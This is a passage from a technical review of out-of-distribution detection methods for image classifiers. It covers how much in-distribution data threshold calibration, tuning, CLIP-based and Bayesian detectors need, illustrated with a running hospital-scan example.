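Calibrating the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors on the training set, usually the largest collection of ID data, makes the threshold too strict. These detectors give training examples higher scores than new ID inputs.

Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared thresholds set on training data with thresholds set on held-out ID data in 96 settings covering images, text and documents. The target was to reject 10% of new ID inputs. Thresholds from training data rejected 19.4% on average, while thresholds from held-out data rejected 10.0%. Balachandran attributes the excess to a change in feature variance between training and test data. Correcting the feature mean alone didn't help, but correcting both the mean and the variance removed about three quarters of the excess.

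The excess appeared in all four families of networks, including frozen general-purpose ones not trained on the task, so overfitting by the network probably isn't the whole explanation. Part of the excess may come from reusing the samples that set the scale of the features, as happens with the Mahalanobis distance.

Lee, Park and Kang had better results with training images. They used half of the images to compute the class means and covariance, and took the reference scores from a separate quarter. At a 5% target, their full method rejected 4.9% of new ID boxes on PASCAL-VOC and 5.0% on BDD100K. They read activations from an earlier layer than most detectors do, which may have reduced the difference between training and new images. Using separate images for the two steps is sensible in any case, but a user would have to test the threshold on new ID inputs to know whether that separation is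 enough.

Splitting the data leaves fewer samples for each purpose. If a hospital has 200 scans, a Mahalanobis detector needs some of them to estimate the covariance and the rest to set the threshold, while the energy score can use all 200 for the threshold.

### Tuning without OOD data

When researchers tune settings such as the percentile in ASH and SCALE on OOD images, the detector's performance depends on which images they choose. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned several detectors on different OOD sets from the OpenOOD benchmark. A detector's FPR95 varied with the set used for tuning, sometimes enough to change the ranking of the detectors.

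They propose tuning on classes that a network hasn't learned:

1. Choose some of the training classes at random and call them OOD.
2. Train a new network with the same architecture on the remaining classes.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes.
4. Find the settings that best separate the omitted classes from the others, on average over these networks.
5. Use those settings with the original network, which was trained on every class.

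The number of classes to omit must also be chosen. Omitting too few captures only a few of the ways an input can be OOD, but omitting too many makes the new networks differ too much from the original. Mondal and colleagues tried several numbers and picked the best using newly drawn samples, though the number made little difference for most detectors.

They compared the method with two substitutes for OOD data: Gaussian noise, and ID images with small adversarial changes that increase the network's error. One of the detectors, PLF, reshapes activations with a function that has seven settings. Another, VRA, has three settings, and the others have one each.

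| Detector | CIFAR-100: noise | CIFAR-100: adversarial | CIFAR-100: omitted classes | ImageNet: noise | ImageNet: adversarial | ImageNet: omitted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ASH-B | 79.1 | 79.2 | 79.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 71.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| VRA | 68.7 | 79.1 | 80.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 |
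| PLF | 67.6 | 80.1 | 80.9 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 |

*AUROC in %, averaged here over the OOD sets for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.*

Tuning on omitted classes gave the best average for VRA and PLF on both datasets. A detector with more settings can fit the peculiarities of noise more closely. For detectors with one setting, the three methods were often about equal, but nearest-neighbour distance did 11 points worse on ImageNet when tuned on noise.

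In Mondal and colleagues' results for the ImageNet ResNet-50, omitted classes gave PLF the highest AUROC on three of the five OOD sets, although they write that this happened on all five. Noise did better on Textures and OpenImage-O.

They also compared tuning on omitted classes with tuning on real OOD images. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct and ASH-B tuned on omitted classes did about as well on near-OOD sets and lost a point or less on far-OOD sets. PLF gained 1.3 points on near-OOD sets but lost 3.4 on far-OOD sets. This is plausible because an omitted class comes from the same collection of photographs as the ID classes and is therefore a near-OOD example.

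The method needs no OOD data, but it needs the whole labelled training set and enough computing power to train many networks (50 for CIFAR-10). The hospital couldn't use it without the vendor's scans, but the vendor could use it and then supply the settings with the network.

The layer is also a setting, and the best choice can depend on how the user sets the threshold. On PASCAL-VOC, Lee, Park and Kang found that with one set of reference scores, distances between logits had a higher AUROC than distances between backbone activations (78.0% versus 74.2%). After they compared boxes within strata and adjusted for the remaining effect of size, the order reversed (76.9% for logits versus 93.0% for backbone activations), so a user who had chosen the layer before making these adjustments would have chosen the worse one.

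A validation set may be too small to distinguish good settings from bad ones. With 100 ID and 100 OOD images, an AUROC of 85% has a standard error of roughly three points. Testing every setting on the same images cancels part of this error, but a one-point difference would still be unreliable.

### Thresholds from unlabelled inputs

A user with no ID samples can start using the network and set the threshold from the inputs that arrive. Begon and Geurts suggest three ways to do this. The one that makes the fewest assumptions is to label a few of these inputs by hand as ID or OOD. They expect a few to be enough because the threshold is a single number. Based on the Beta distribution, 99 inputs labelled as ID would leave an error of about 2.2 points.

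If nobody can label the inputs, the user can assume that some share of them is OOD and reject that share. This sets the number of rejections, which is useful if a doctor has time to review only 5% of scans, but it doesn't control the errors. If a hospital assumes 5% and the true share is 1%, it will reject at least 4% of its ID scans. If the true share is 10%, it will accept at least half of the OOD scans. Even a correct assumption gives the right decisions only if the scores separate the two groups completely. In the Gaussian example above, with a true OOD share of 5%, the detector would catch about 52% of OOD scans, and nearly half of the scans it rejected would be ID.

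An upper limit on the OOD share is a safer assumption. If at most 20% of scans are OOD, at least 80% are ID, so rejecting the lowest-scoring 4% of all scans can't reject more than 5% of the ID ones. However, the detector may miss most OOD scans when there are many of them.

Begon and Geurts's remaining option is to split the scores into two clusters so that the variance within each is as small as possible. They say the OOD distribution has to be stable and its scores far from the ID scores. The OOD inputs also have to be common enough to form a cluster. Suppose the ID scores are Gaussian, and 1% of inputs are OOD and score eight standard deviations below the ID average. Separating the OOD inputs from the ID inputs leaves more variance within the clusters than splitting near the middle of the ID scores, so the method would reject about 40% of ID inputs. If no inputs are OOD, it would reject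 half.

The hospital might instead recalibrate on accepted scans, treating them as ID data, but then the threshold would keep rising. Each reset would reject the lowest-scoring 5% of the scans accepted before it, so after ten resets, acceptance of ID scans would have fallen from 95% to about 57%.

Balachandran's more careful method estimates an upper limit on the OOD share, uses it as in the 20% example, and adds a margin for sampling error. The estimate needs stored ID samples, though they can be slightly out of date. With a 10% target, the method rejected 4.2% of ID inputs on average and caught a median of 67% of the OOD inputs that an ideal threshold would have caught.

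Part of this loss is unavoidable without labels. If the lowest scores become more common, either the ID inputs have changed or more OOD inputs have arrived, and the scores can be the same in both cases. Balachandran proves that a method limited to rejecting 10% of ID inputs in the first case may catch at most 69% of OOD inputs in the second, if OOD inputs make up 5% of the total. A specialist can tell the two cases apart by labelling some of the low-scoring scans, because an eleventh disease and an unusual case of the tenth may have the same score but would be diagnosed differently.

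## Classifiers built from a few examples per class

So far, the hospital has had a well-trained network but too few scans for the detector. If it also has to build the network from a handful of scans, the shortage is more serious because it affects the network's activations as well as the statistics computed from them.

The good results with tiny calibration sets don't carry over to classifiers trained on a few examples per class. AdaSCALE needed only ten images and nearest-neighbour distance only 1% of ImageNet, but both used networks trained on more than a million images. If a network has learned ten diseases from 20 scans each, its activations may not separate those diseases from an eleventh, and more calibration data won't fix that. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, point out that a network can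 also overfit a small training set and then make confident predictions even for OOD inputs.

One way around the shortage is to start from a large model already trained on other data. Lu and colleagues sort detectors built this way by whether they use no ID examples (zero-shot), a few (few-shot) or the full set (full-shot).

### Class names in place of images

OpenAI's CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million image-text pairs so that an image's vector is closer in direction to its own caption's vector than to other captions' vectors. To build a classifier without any ID images, a user puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a dog" and assigns each image to the phrase whose vector is closest to the image's.

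Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned this classifier into a detector called maximum concept matching (MCM). If *s*ₖ is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the vector for class *k*, and T is a temperature, the score is

*S*(*x*) = maxₖ exp(*s*ₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/T)

MCM is the maximum softmax probability with cosines in place of logits. The softmax helps because some images have fairly high cosines with every class name. Suppose an ID image has cosines of (0.30, 0.20, 0.19) with three names, and an OOD image has (0.31, 0.29, 0.28). The largest cosine alone would rank the OOD image higher. With a softmax temperature of 1, MCM gives the ID image 0.357 and the OOD image 0.339. On ImageNet, the softmax raised the average AUROC from 83.6% to 90.8%.

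The cosines differ so little that, at T = 1, MCM ranks images almost entirely by the gap between the largest cosine and the mean. A higher temperature lowers the scores but hardly changes their order, which probably explains why Ming and colleagues got similar results with T = 10.

They also tested detectors that use ImageNet's training images on top of the same image encoder.

| Detector | ID images used | AUROC |
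|---|---|---|
| MCM | None | 90.8 |
| Maximum softmax probability, trained linear layer | Training set | 82.0 |
| Energy, trained linear layer | Training set | 92.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Training set | 73.1 |

*Average over four OOD sets of plants, scenes and textures, in %.*

MCM, which uses only class names, beat two of the three detectors that used real images. The third, the energy score, did better than MCM both here and with a larger version of CLIP (93.5% versus 91.5%), so ID images are still worth using when a user has them.

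With narrower ID sets of cars, food, pets or birds, MCM's average AUROC was between 98.7% and 99.9%. These are easy tests, because a photograph of a car looks nothing like one of a plant or a close-up of fabric. MCM still reached 98.7% in a harder test, where the ID and OOD sets contained similar classes, such as dogs and wolves.

### What zero-shot detection still depends on

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) defines "zero-shot" only in terms of ID images, so a method can train on other datasets and still count as zero-shot. MCM relies on far more training data than any detector in the earlier sections, but the user doesn't have to collect it.

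The user still needs in-distribution images to set the threshold, because it would be hard to guess. With 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues used a threshold of about 0.011, barely above the 0.010 that a uniform output would give. The threshold would change with the number of classes.

The temperature may also need adjusting. Ming and colleagues almost always used T = 1, but *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) states that the right value depends on the dataset.

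A more serious limitation is that the class names have to refer to things that CLIP's training data covered well. *COOkeD* (2025) compares zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-18 trained on the task's own images. On texture classification, an unfamiliar domain for CLIP, zero-shot CLIP detected near-OOD images very poorly and the small ResNet did much better. A hospital scan showing a disease outside the classifier's classes would also be a near-OOD input in a specialised domain.

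*Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that the source of the pretraining data affects OOD detection more than its quantity does. Among CLIP models trained on the same source, those that classified the ID images more accurately also detected OOD images better. The hospital could therefore use classification accuracy to choose between such models, but measuring it would require labelled scans.

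### Overlap between pretraining and test data

Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the classes in the task, regardless of what was in CLIP's pretraining data. If the task is to classify dogs, a wolf is OOD even if the pretraining data contained thousands of captioned images of wolves. Those captions probably help detection, because training on them makes the image encoder place wolf images near the word "wolf" and away from the names of dog breeds.

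Benchmarks built from everyday photographs therefore mostly test whether CLIP can exclude familiar things that aren't on the user's list. They don't measure how well it would detect something missing from its pretraining data, such as a newly discovered disease. An ordinary classifier trained only on ID images has never seen the unlisted things, so comparing the two kinds of detector on these benchmarks favours CLIP.

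The test images may also resemble the pretraining images. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared a small subset of CLIP's pretraining data with robustness test sets and found similar images in both. According to the paper, this overlap may explain CLIP's accuracy on some of these sets. The experiments tested classification rather than OOD detection, so the effect on AUROC is unknown.

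### Learning a prompt from a few images

A user with a few labelled images per class can adjust CLIP to the task. An early method, CoOp, replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from the images and leaves both encoders unchanged. If all classes share 16 vectors of 512 numbers each, CoOp learns 8,192 numbers, far fewer than a 512-by-512 covariance matrix contains.

CoOp can learn the wrong things from so few images. If most of the dog photographs show grass, training may move the vector for "dog" towards grass, and an OOD photograph of a lawn then gets a high score. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, use the backgrounds of ID images as substitutes for OOD images to prevent this:

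1. Divide each training image into a 14 by 14 grid, and take CLIP's vector for each of the 196 regions.
2. Compare each region with all the class names. If the image's true class isn't among the 200 closest of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, treat the region as background.
3. Adjust the prompt vectors so that the whole image matches its true class, while the probabilities for background regions become as uniform as possible.
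4. Score new images with MCM, or with GL-MCM, which adds the highest class probability found in any single region.

Miyai and colleagues tested both scores with different numbers of images per class.

| ID images per class | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM | CoOp, GL-MCM | LoCoOp, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard prompt) | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 90.0 | 91.5 | 90.3 | 92.1 |
| 4 | 90.9 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 |
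| 8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 91.5 | 93.3 |
| 16 | 91.9 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 93.5 |

*AUROC in %, averaged over the same four OOD sets, with ImageNet as the ID set.*

More images help, but with diminishing returns. With GL-MCM, the first image per class gives LoCoOp about half of the total improvement, and going from eight to 16 images adds only 0.2 points. The average FPR95 worsens slightly at that step, from 28.2% to 28.7%. With only one image per class, CoOp does worse than the standard prompt.

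The averages combine very different results on individual OOD sets. On textures, LoCoOp with GL-MCM lowered the FPR95 from 57.9% with the standard prompt to 42.3% with 16 images per class. On iNaturalist, the FPR95 rose from 15.2% with the standard prompt to 24.6% with one image per class, and was still 16.1% with 16 images.

Each result is an average of three runs, and Miyai and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. The choice of images could matter a lot when there is only one per class. If the AUROC of single runs had a standard deviation of just half a point, the difference between two three-run averages would have a typical error of 0.4 points, which is more than the gain from going from eight images per class to 16.

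One image per class adds up to 1,000 images on ImageNet, and all of them help train the same shared prompt. With ten diseases, the hospital would have ten scans for training and would need other scans to set the threshold.

Miyai and colleagues tuned LoCoOp's two main settings with 16 images per class, on the same four OOD sets they used to report results, and used those settings for every sample size. A user with one image per class couldn't repeat that search. It probably biases the results only slightly, since performance hardly changed unless the settings were extreme.

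Changing the wording of the prompt can help about as much as adding one image per class. Ming and colleagues averaged the vectors from five phrases, such as "a blurry photo of a dog", and lowered the FPR95 of the larger CLIP model from 38.2% to 35.2%. With the smaller model, one image per class lowered LoCoOp's FPR95 with MCM from 42.8% to 40.2%.

### Adding names of classes outside the task

Fang, Easwaran and Genest (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection*, also give the detector prompts for OOD classes. Their method, AMCN, works as follows:

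1. Learn a prompt for each ID class, much as CoOp does.
2. Take names from other datasets that aren't ID classes, and make 50 OOD prompts with learned openings and fixed names.
3. Make another 50 OOD prompts in which the names are learned too, starting from real ones.
4. Train all the prompts so that ID images are close to their own class's prompt and far from the OOD prompts.
5. Set a separate threshold for each class from the mean and standard deviation of its training images' scores. An input that fails every class's threshold is OOD.

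The fifth step is meant to account for some classes being more varied than others, but variation is hard to estimate from a few images. A standard deviation estimated from eight images is typically off by about 27%. With one image, the paper's formula divides by zero, so the one-image version must do something else. The thresholds also come from the training images, which tends to make them too strict.

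The table compares AMCN with LoCoOp, using the LoCoOp results from Miyai and colleagues.

| Detector | Images per class | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GL-MCM, standard prompt | 0 | 90.8 | 35.5 |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 1 | 92.1 | 33.5 |
| AMCN | 1 | 93.4 | 28.5 |
| LoCoOp with GL-MCM | 8 | 93.3 | 28.2 |
| AMCN | 8 | 95.0 | 28.0 |

*All results in %. AMCN's averages are recalculated from the four OOD sets because the published averages don't match them.*

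AMCN clearly outperforms LoCoOp with one image per class. With eight, AMCN has a higher AUROC, but the two methods have nearly the same FPR95. Fang and colleagues report a larger advantage because they compare AMCN with LoCoOp's weaker version, which uses plain MCM. Their tables don't include results for four or 16 images per class.

AMCN's OOD names give it information that LoCoOp doesn't have. Without the fixed names, AMCN's AUROC on textures fell from 89.9% to 85.7% with one image per class and from 93.4% to 88.4% with eight. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual zero-shot and few-shot labels because they reflect the number of ID images but not what a method gets from text about OOD classes. The hospital could easily list diseases outside its ten, but the list might not help with a disease that nobody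 thought to include.

Fang and colleagues also chose the number of OOD prompts by testing on iNaturalist, and chose the training-loss weights by testing on SUN, a set of scenes. Both datasets are among the four OOD sets in the results. The number of prompts mattered more than the loss weights, which made little difference.

These four sets may no longer be the best way to compare detectors. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) argue that performance on conventional benchmarks is saturated. On three harder benchmarks, recent CLIP-based methods all had some difficulty, and none was consistently best.

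### Bayesian networks trained on small sets

Raina and Schmah studied networks trained on at most 5,000 images. A Bayesian neural network learns a probability distribution for each weight rather than a single value, starting from a prior that the user chooses. To score an input, they drew 500 sets of weights, ran the input through each resulting network and averaged the outputs. The networks' outputs may be similar for inputs near the training images and differ for other inputs, so averaging can reduce false confidence on OOD inputs.

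They compared four scores in ordinary and Bayesian versions:

- the entropy of the class probabilities, which is higher when the prediction is less certain
- the maximum logit
- nearest-neighbour distance between logit vectors
- a class-aware version of that distance, which also rewards inputs that are close to one class and far from the others

A fifth score, mutual information, exists only for Bayesian networks. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, so it measures how much the predictions disagree. If two networks each give two classes a probability of 50%, the mutual information is zero. If each is certain of a different class, the average prediction is the same but the mutual information is 0.69. For entropy, mutual information and both distances, a high value indicates an OOD input.

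The first experiment used 500, 1,000 or 5,000 images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A fifth of these were set aside for validation, so the smallest training set had 400 images, or about 40 per digit. The second experiment used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | Network | MNIST, 500 | MNIST, 1,000 | MNIST, 5,000 | CIFAR-10, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Ordinary | 46.8 | 73.3 | 79.4 | 90.5 |
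| Entropy | Bayesian | 85.8 | 91.8 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Maximum logit | Ordinary | 41.4 | 50.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |
| Maximum logit | Bayesian | 89.2 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 92.6 |
| Nearest neighbour | Ordinary | 86.0 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 81.8 |
| Nearest neighbour | Bayesian | 84.6 | 86.5 | 92.5 | 81.3 |
| Class-aware neighbour | Ordinary | 84.9 | 87.0 | 94.0 | 90.3 |
| Class-aware neighbour | Bayesian | 90.4 | 93.8 | 96.4 | 90.9 |
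| Mutual information | Bayesian | 86.7 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 68.7 |

*AUROC in %, averaged over four OOD sets for each ID set.*

With 500 digits, the ordinary network's entropy and maximum logit do worse than guessing. Against Omniglot, a set of characters from other alphabets, the maximum logit has an AUROC of 5.6%, so the network almost always gives a higher top logit to an unknown character than to a digit. The Bayesian network largely fixes this. But nearest-neighbour distance works fairly well on the ordinary network, and the Bayesian version doesn't improve it, so Raina and Schmah's claim of a consistent Bayesian advantage is too broad.

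Part of the Bayesian network's advantage may come from better classification. With 500 images, it classified 92.6% of digits correctly, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network. With 5,000, the accuracies were almost equal (97.9% and 97.0%), but the Bayesian entropy score still led by 16 points, so accuracy can't explain the whole advantage.

The prior in the MNIST experiment is a mixture of two Gaussians centred on zero. It contains no information about images, but it limits overfitting by making large weights unlikely unless the data support them. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the prior and how much from averaging 500 networks. A comparison with an average of several ordinary networks would have helped to separate the two effects.

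In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the prior is centred on the weights of a network trained on ImageNet, so it contains information from more than a million labelled images. The ordinary network started from the same weights, and the Bayesian method added little beyond this pretraining, with its versions of the four shared scores within two points of the ordinary ones. ImageNet also shares many kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10 and with CIFAR-100, which is one of the OOD sets, so the overlap problem isn't limited to CLIP.

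A poor choice of prior can also make a score much worse. Mutual information did well on MNIST but had an AUROC of only 68.7% on CIFAR-10. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the simpler prior in the second experiment, which gives each weight a single Gaussian, but the dataset and network also changed.

The published standard deviations measure variation between OOD sets, so they don't show how much the results would change with a different sample of 500 digits. If the hospital had no suitable pretrained model, the MNIST experiment would be the closest comparison, but scans of ten diseases are much harder to classify than digits, and 40 training images per disease might not be enough.

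## The case for needing little data at deployment

Although setting a threshold always takes some in-distribution data, researchers argue for keeping the requirement small, and they give different reasons:

- Begon and Geurts argue that the training data may be private, too large to pass on, withheld from competitors or simply lost.
- Djurisic and colleagues argue that large models are hard to retrain, so improvements should work on a finished network. They count it as an advantage that ASH needs no training statistics.
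- Wang and colleagues cite privacy, and add that a user should be able to update a detector without going back to the training data.
- Regmi argues that keeping all the training data is impractical at large scale, and that developers of large models often don't disclose it.

These reasons support different conclusions. The difficulty of retraining is a reason to use any post-hoc detector, including Mahalanobis distance, because none of them changes the network. Regmi's argument is a reason to prefer detectors that need few samples, but he considers a minimal amount of ID data practical in most situations.

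### Access to in-distribution data

A hospital that can't get the vendor's training scans can still collect in-distribution scans from its own patients every day. Begon and Geurts accept this and recommend collecting a few samples while the model is in use, then adjusting the threshold and the weights in their combined score, 1C-Sum. Their sample-free setting therefore applies mainly to the start of a deployment.

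Once the hospital has collected scans to set a threshold, it needs little more effort to compute a cap or a ranked profile. AdaSCALE needed only ten in-distribution images on ResNet-50, while ASH and SCALE, which need none for their scores, fail on some transformers. Needing ten fewer scans would therefore be a poor reason to choose a detector.

Class means are harder to get this way. If one patient in 500 has the rarest disease, there is an 82% chance that none of 99 consecutive patients has it. A specialist would also have to label the scans. The access argument is therefore much stronger against detectors that need labelled examples of every class than against those that need a percentile.

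Labelled deployment data can improve the score as well as the threshold. Begon and Geurts trained a linear classifier on all their scores, using half of the CIFAR-10 test images and half of each OOD set. On the remaining images, its AUROC was 90.8% for Tiny ImageNet and 96.1% for LSUN, compared with 88.9% and 91.6% for 1C-Sum. But the classifier had trained on the same kind of OOD images it had to detect, and a hospital could rarely arrange that.

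### OOD inputs among the collected samples

Scans collected in routine use may include OOD scans. If 1% are OOD, ten random scans have a 90% chance of containing none, but 100 have only a 37% chance. This favours detectors that need few samples, because a specialist can check ten scans by hand much more easily than 10,000.

If nobody checks the scans, the harm depends on what the detector computes from them. Suppose a share ε of the images is OOD and the user sets ReAct's cap at the 90th percentile of all their activations. Whatever values the OOD activations have, the cap must fall between these two percentiles of the ID activations:

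(0.9 − ε)/(1 − ε) and 0.9/(1 − ε)

With 5% contamination, the percentile ranges from the 89.5th to the 94.7th. ReAct worked about equally well across that range on ResNet-50, so a little contamination should hardly affect it.

Thresholds are more sensitive because OOD inputs tend to have the lowest scores, which determine the threshold. The table uses the earlier Gaussian example, in which the OOD mean is two standard deviations below the ID mean. The user sets the threshold to reject the lowest 5% of a large, contaminated calibration set.

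| OOD share of calibration set | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.4% | 38% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 48% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 61% |
| 20% | 0.3% | 76% |

The error is hard to notice in use. The detector rejects fewer ID scans than intended, so doctors see fewer false alarms, but it also lets more OOD scans through.

A covariance matrix can be worse affected if the OOD inputs resemble one another, as scans from a faulty machine might. Suppose ID activations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and the OOD inputs are displaced by δ in that direction. If the user fits a single Gaussian to the mixture, the OOD inputs pull the mean towards themselves and increase the variance. Their average position then has a squared distance of

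(1 − ε)²δ² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²)

For δ = 10, the squared distance is 100 with clean data and about 16 with 5% contamination. At that level of contamination, the squared distance cannot exceed (1 − ε)/ε = 19, however far away the OOD inputs are. With 512 activations, the squared distances of ordinary ID inputs vary by about 32 around an average of 512, so a difference of 19 would be easy to miss.

For nearest-neighbour distance, the number of similar OOD inputs in the store matters more than their share of it. Five similar faulty scans in the store would give further scans like them high in-distribution scores only if *k* is 5 or less.

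### Letting the detector label its own samples

A hospital might use the detector to separate ID scans from OOD ones, then update the detector with the result. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on medical images, using healthy chest X-rays, finger X-rays and healthy retinal photographs as the ID sets. After fitting a detector to ID images, they gave it unlabelled batches of 50 or 100 images, of which 10% or 20% were OOD. The current detector labelled each batch, and they trained the next version on those labels.

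They averaged the FPR95 over the whole process rather than measuring it only at the end. A Mahalanobis detector that never changed averaged 57.4% across the three datasets. Four of the six existing adaptive methods did worse, with averages from 59.1% to 86.3%, and the other two averaged 50.4% and 51.0%. The researchers' own method, CSO, had the best average, at 44.8%, although those two methods did slightly better on the retinal photographs.

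CSO fits one detector to the images labelled ID and another to those labelled OOD, then subtracts a multiple of the second detector's score from the first's. It estimates each detector's uncertainty by refitting the covariance to random resamples of the data. When few suspected OOD images are available, the second detector's score gets little weight.

This caution matters even when the labels are correct. In a test on CIFAR-10 with one class as ID, plain nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 81.7%. Subtracting a score based on five genuine OOD images lowered the AUROC to 75.6%. The AUROC of CSO's version rose from 87.6% without OOD images to 91.8% with five.

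The medical tests also had a higher share of OOD images than many hospitals would. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of ID images, and 500 new images arrive. If 20% are OOD, it flags about 20 ID images and up to 100 OOD ones. If only 1% are OOD, it flags about 25 ID images and at most five OOD ones, so most of the images it learns to treat as OOD would be ID.

### Storage and computing time

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations, and the ImageNet training set has about 1.28 million images. At four bytes per number, the detectors store very different amounts.

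| What the detector stores | Size |
|---|---|
| Activations of every training image | 10.5 GB |
| Activations of 1% of the images | 105 MB |
| Class means and a shared covariance matrix | 25 MB |
| Ranked profile | 8 KB |
| ReAct's cap | 4 bytes |

The network's weights take up about 102 MB, so only the full store is large in comparison. Wang and colleagues report 20 GB, which is roughly what the same store would take up at eight bytes per number. Nearest-neighbour distance worked almost as well with 1% of the images, so storage is a weak argument against it on most computers, though it could matter on a small device.

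Searching the full store takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per image, compared with roughly four billion for the network. Keeping only 1% of the store reduces the search to 26 million. Mahalanobis distance needs only a few million multiplications if the user transforms the class means in advance.

Some detectors that store little or nothing take longer to run, and the extra computation doesn't always improve detection. ODIN alters the image and divides the logits by a temperature. On Begon and Geurts's CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, its AUROC was 87.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 92.4% on LSUN, while using the same temperature without altering the image gave 88.7% and 92.7%. On ImageNet networks, however, ODIN ranked well above the temperature-only version.

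AdaSCALE needs only a small calibration set, but it takes about three times as long as SCALE. ReAct stores one number and adds almost no computation, so a user who mainly wants to limit storage and computation has little reason to require a score that uses no in-distribution statistics.

Labels could be the hospital's largest expense. With 2,048 activations and ten diseases, a specialist would have to label at least 206 scans per disease, or 2,060 in total, before the shared covariance matrix had an inverse. The matrix itself would take up only 17 MB.

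### Updating the network

Stored statistics go out of date when a vendor retrains the network. Recomputing them needs little computing power, since at 1,000 images per second the whole ImageNet training set takes about 21 minutes. Having the images is harder. A small calibration set makes this easier because the hospital can keep ten or 100 scans and run them through every new version.

With ClaFR, the user only has to decompose the new weight matrix, which already includes any added classes. But the scores may have shifted, so the user still needs ID inputs to reset the threshold.

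Gupta and colleagues provide the most extensive test of detectors on changing networks. They split CIFAR-100's classes into 5, 10 or 20 groups and trained a ResNet-32 on one group at a time. At each stage, the classes learned so far counted as ID and the later ones as OOD. They tested more than 450 combinations of training methods and detectors.

The maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and entropy scores were the most reliable. Mahalanobis distance did much worse with almost every training method. This supports the maintenance argument, but the benchmark put Mahalanobis distance at a disadvantage that a user could avoid. After each stage, Gupta and colleagues added statistics for the new classes without recomputing those for the old ones, so the old class means described activations that the network no longer produced.

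Many of the training methods kept 2,000 old images to reduce forgetting. Those images would be enough to recompute the means and covariance of 64 activations, the number in a standard ResNet-32. Under the Gaussian formula, using 20 images for each of 100 classes would raise the expected squared distance by only about 9%. Gupta and colleagues suggest using the stored images differently. But a hospital that can't keep old scans for privacy reasons would not have them.

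Mahalanobis distance did well with one method, iCaRL, which classifies images by their nearest class mean. The distance's AUROC was 12 points higher with iCaRL than when the network trained on all the data so far. Gupta and colleagues also point to earlier work in which Mahalanobis distance worked well on networks that protect the parameters used for old classes. The statistics of the old activations remain valid if those activations don't change.

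Detectors without ID statistics need maintenance too. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability, which stores nothing.

| Training method | 5 stages | 10 stages | 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on all data so far | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Mix stored old images with new ones | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| iCaRL | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| LwF, which limits changes to the outputs | 65.4 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
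| DynamicER, which adds parts to the network | 63.9 | 58.3 | 54.0 |

*AUROC in %, calculated from the published scores and changes.*

With full access to old data, the number of stages makes no difference to the score. Without that access, the score gets worse as the number of stages grows, and DynamicER ends close to chance. These networks had forgotten much of what they learned, and a detector that uses only the network's output can't restore it. A detector without ID statistics removes one maintenance task, but the network may still need the old data.

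### Changes in the in-distribution data

The inputs can also change while the network stays the same, as when the hospital replaces its scanner. If the new scanner lowers every ID score by half a standard deviation, a threshold that used to reject 5% of ID scans would reject about 13%, assuming Gaussian scores. With a shift of one standard deviation, it would reject 26%. A sample-free detector has the same problem, since its threshold is also fixed.

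Regmi tested how well detectors rank inputs when the in-distribution set contains altered images, including corrupted photographs, artistic renditions, a newer collection of photographs, and pictures taken under different lighting and camera settings.

| Detector | Near-OOD, usual ID images | Near-OOD, with altered ID images | Far-OOD, usual ID images | Far-OOD, with altered ID images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
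| ASH | 61.1 | 52.0 | 74.4 | 65.7 |
| SCALE | 70.4 | 52.3 | 84.1 | 69.0 |
| ReAct | 72.5 | 51.4 | 87.7 | 69.5 |
| OptFS | 73.9 | 52.2 | 89.7 | 71.4 |
| AdaSCALE | 80.5 | 55.0 | 92.7 | 72.4 |

*AUROC in %, averaged over eight ImageNet networks.*

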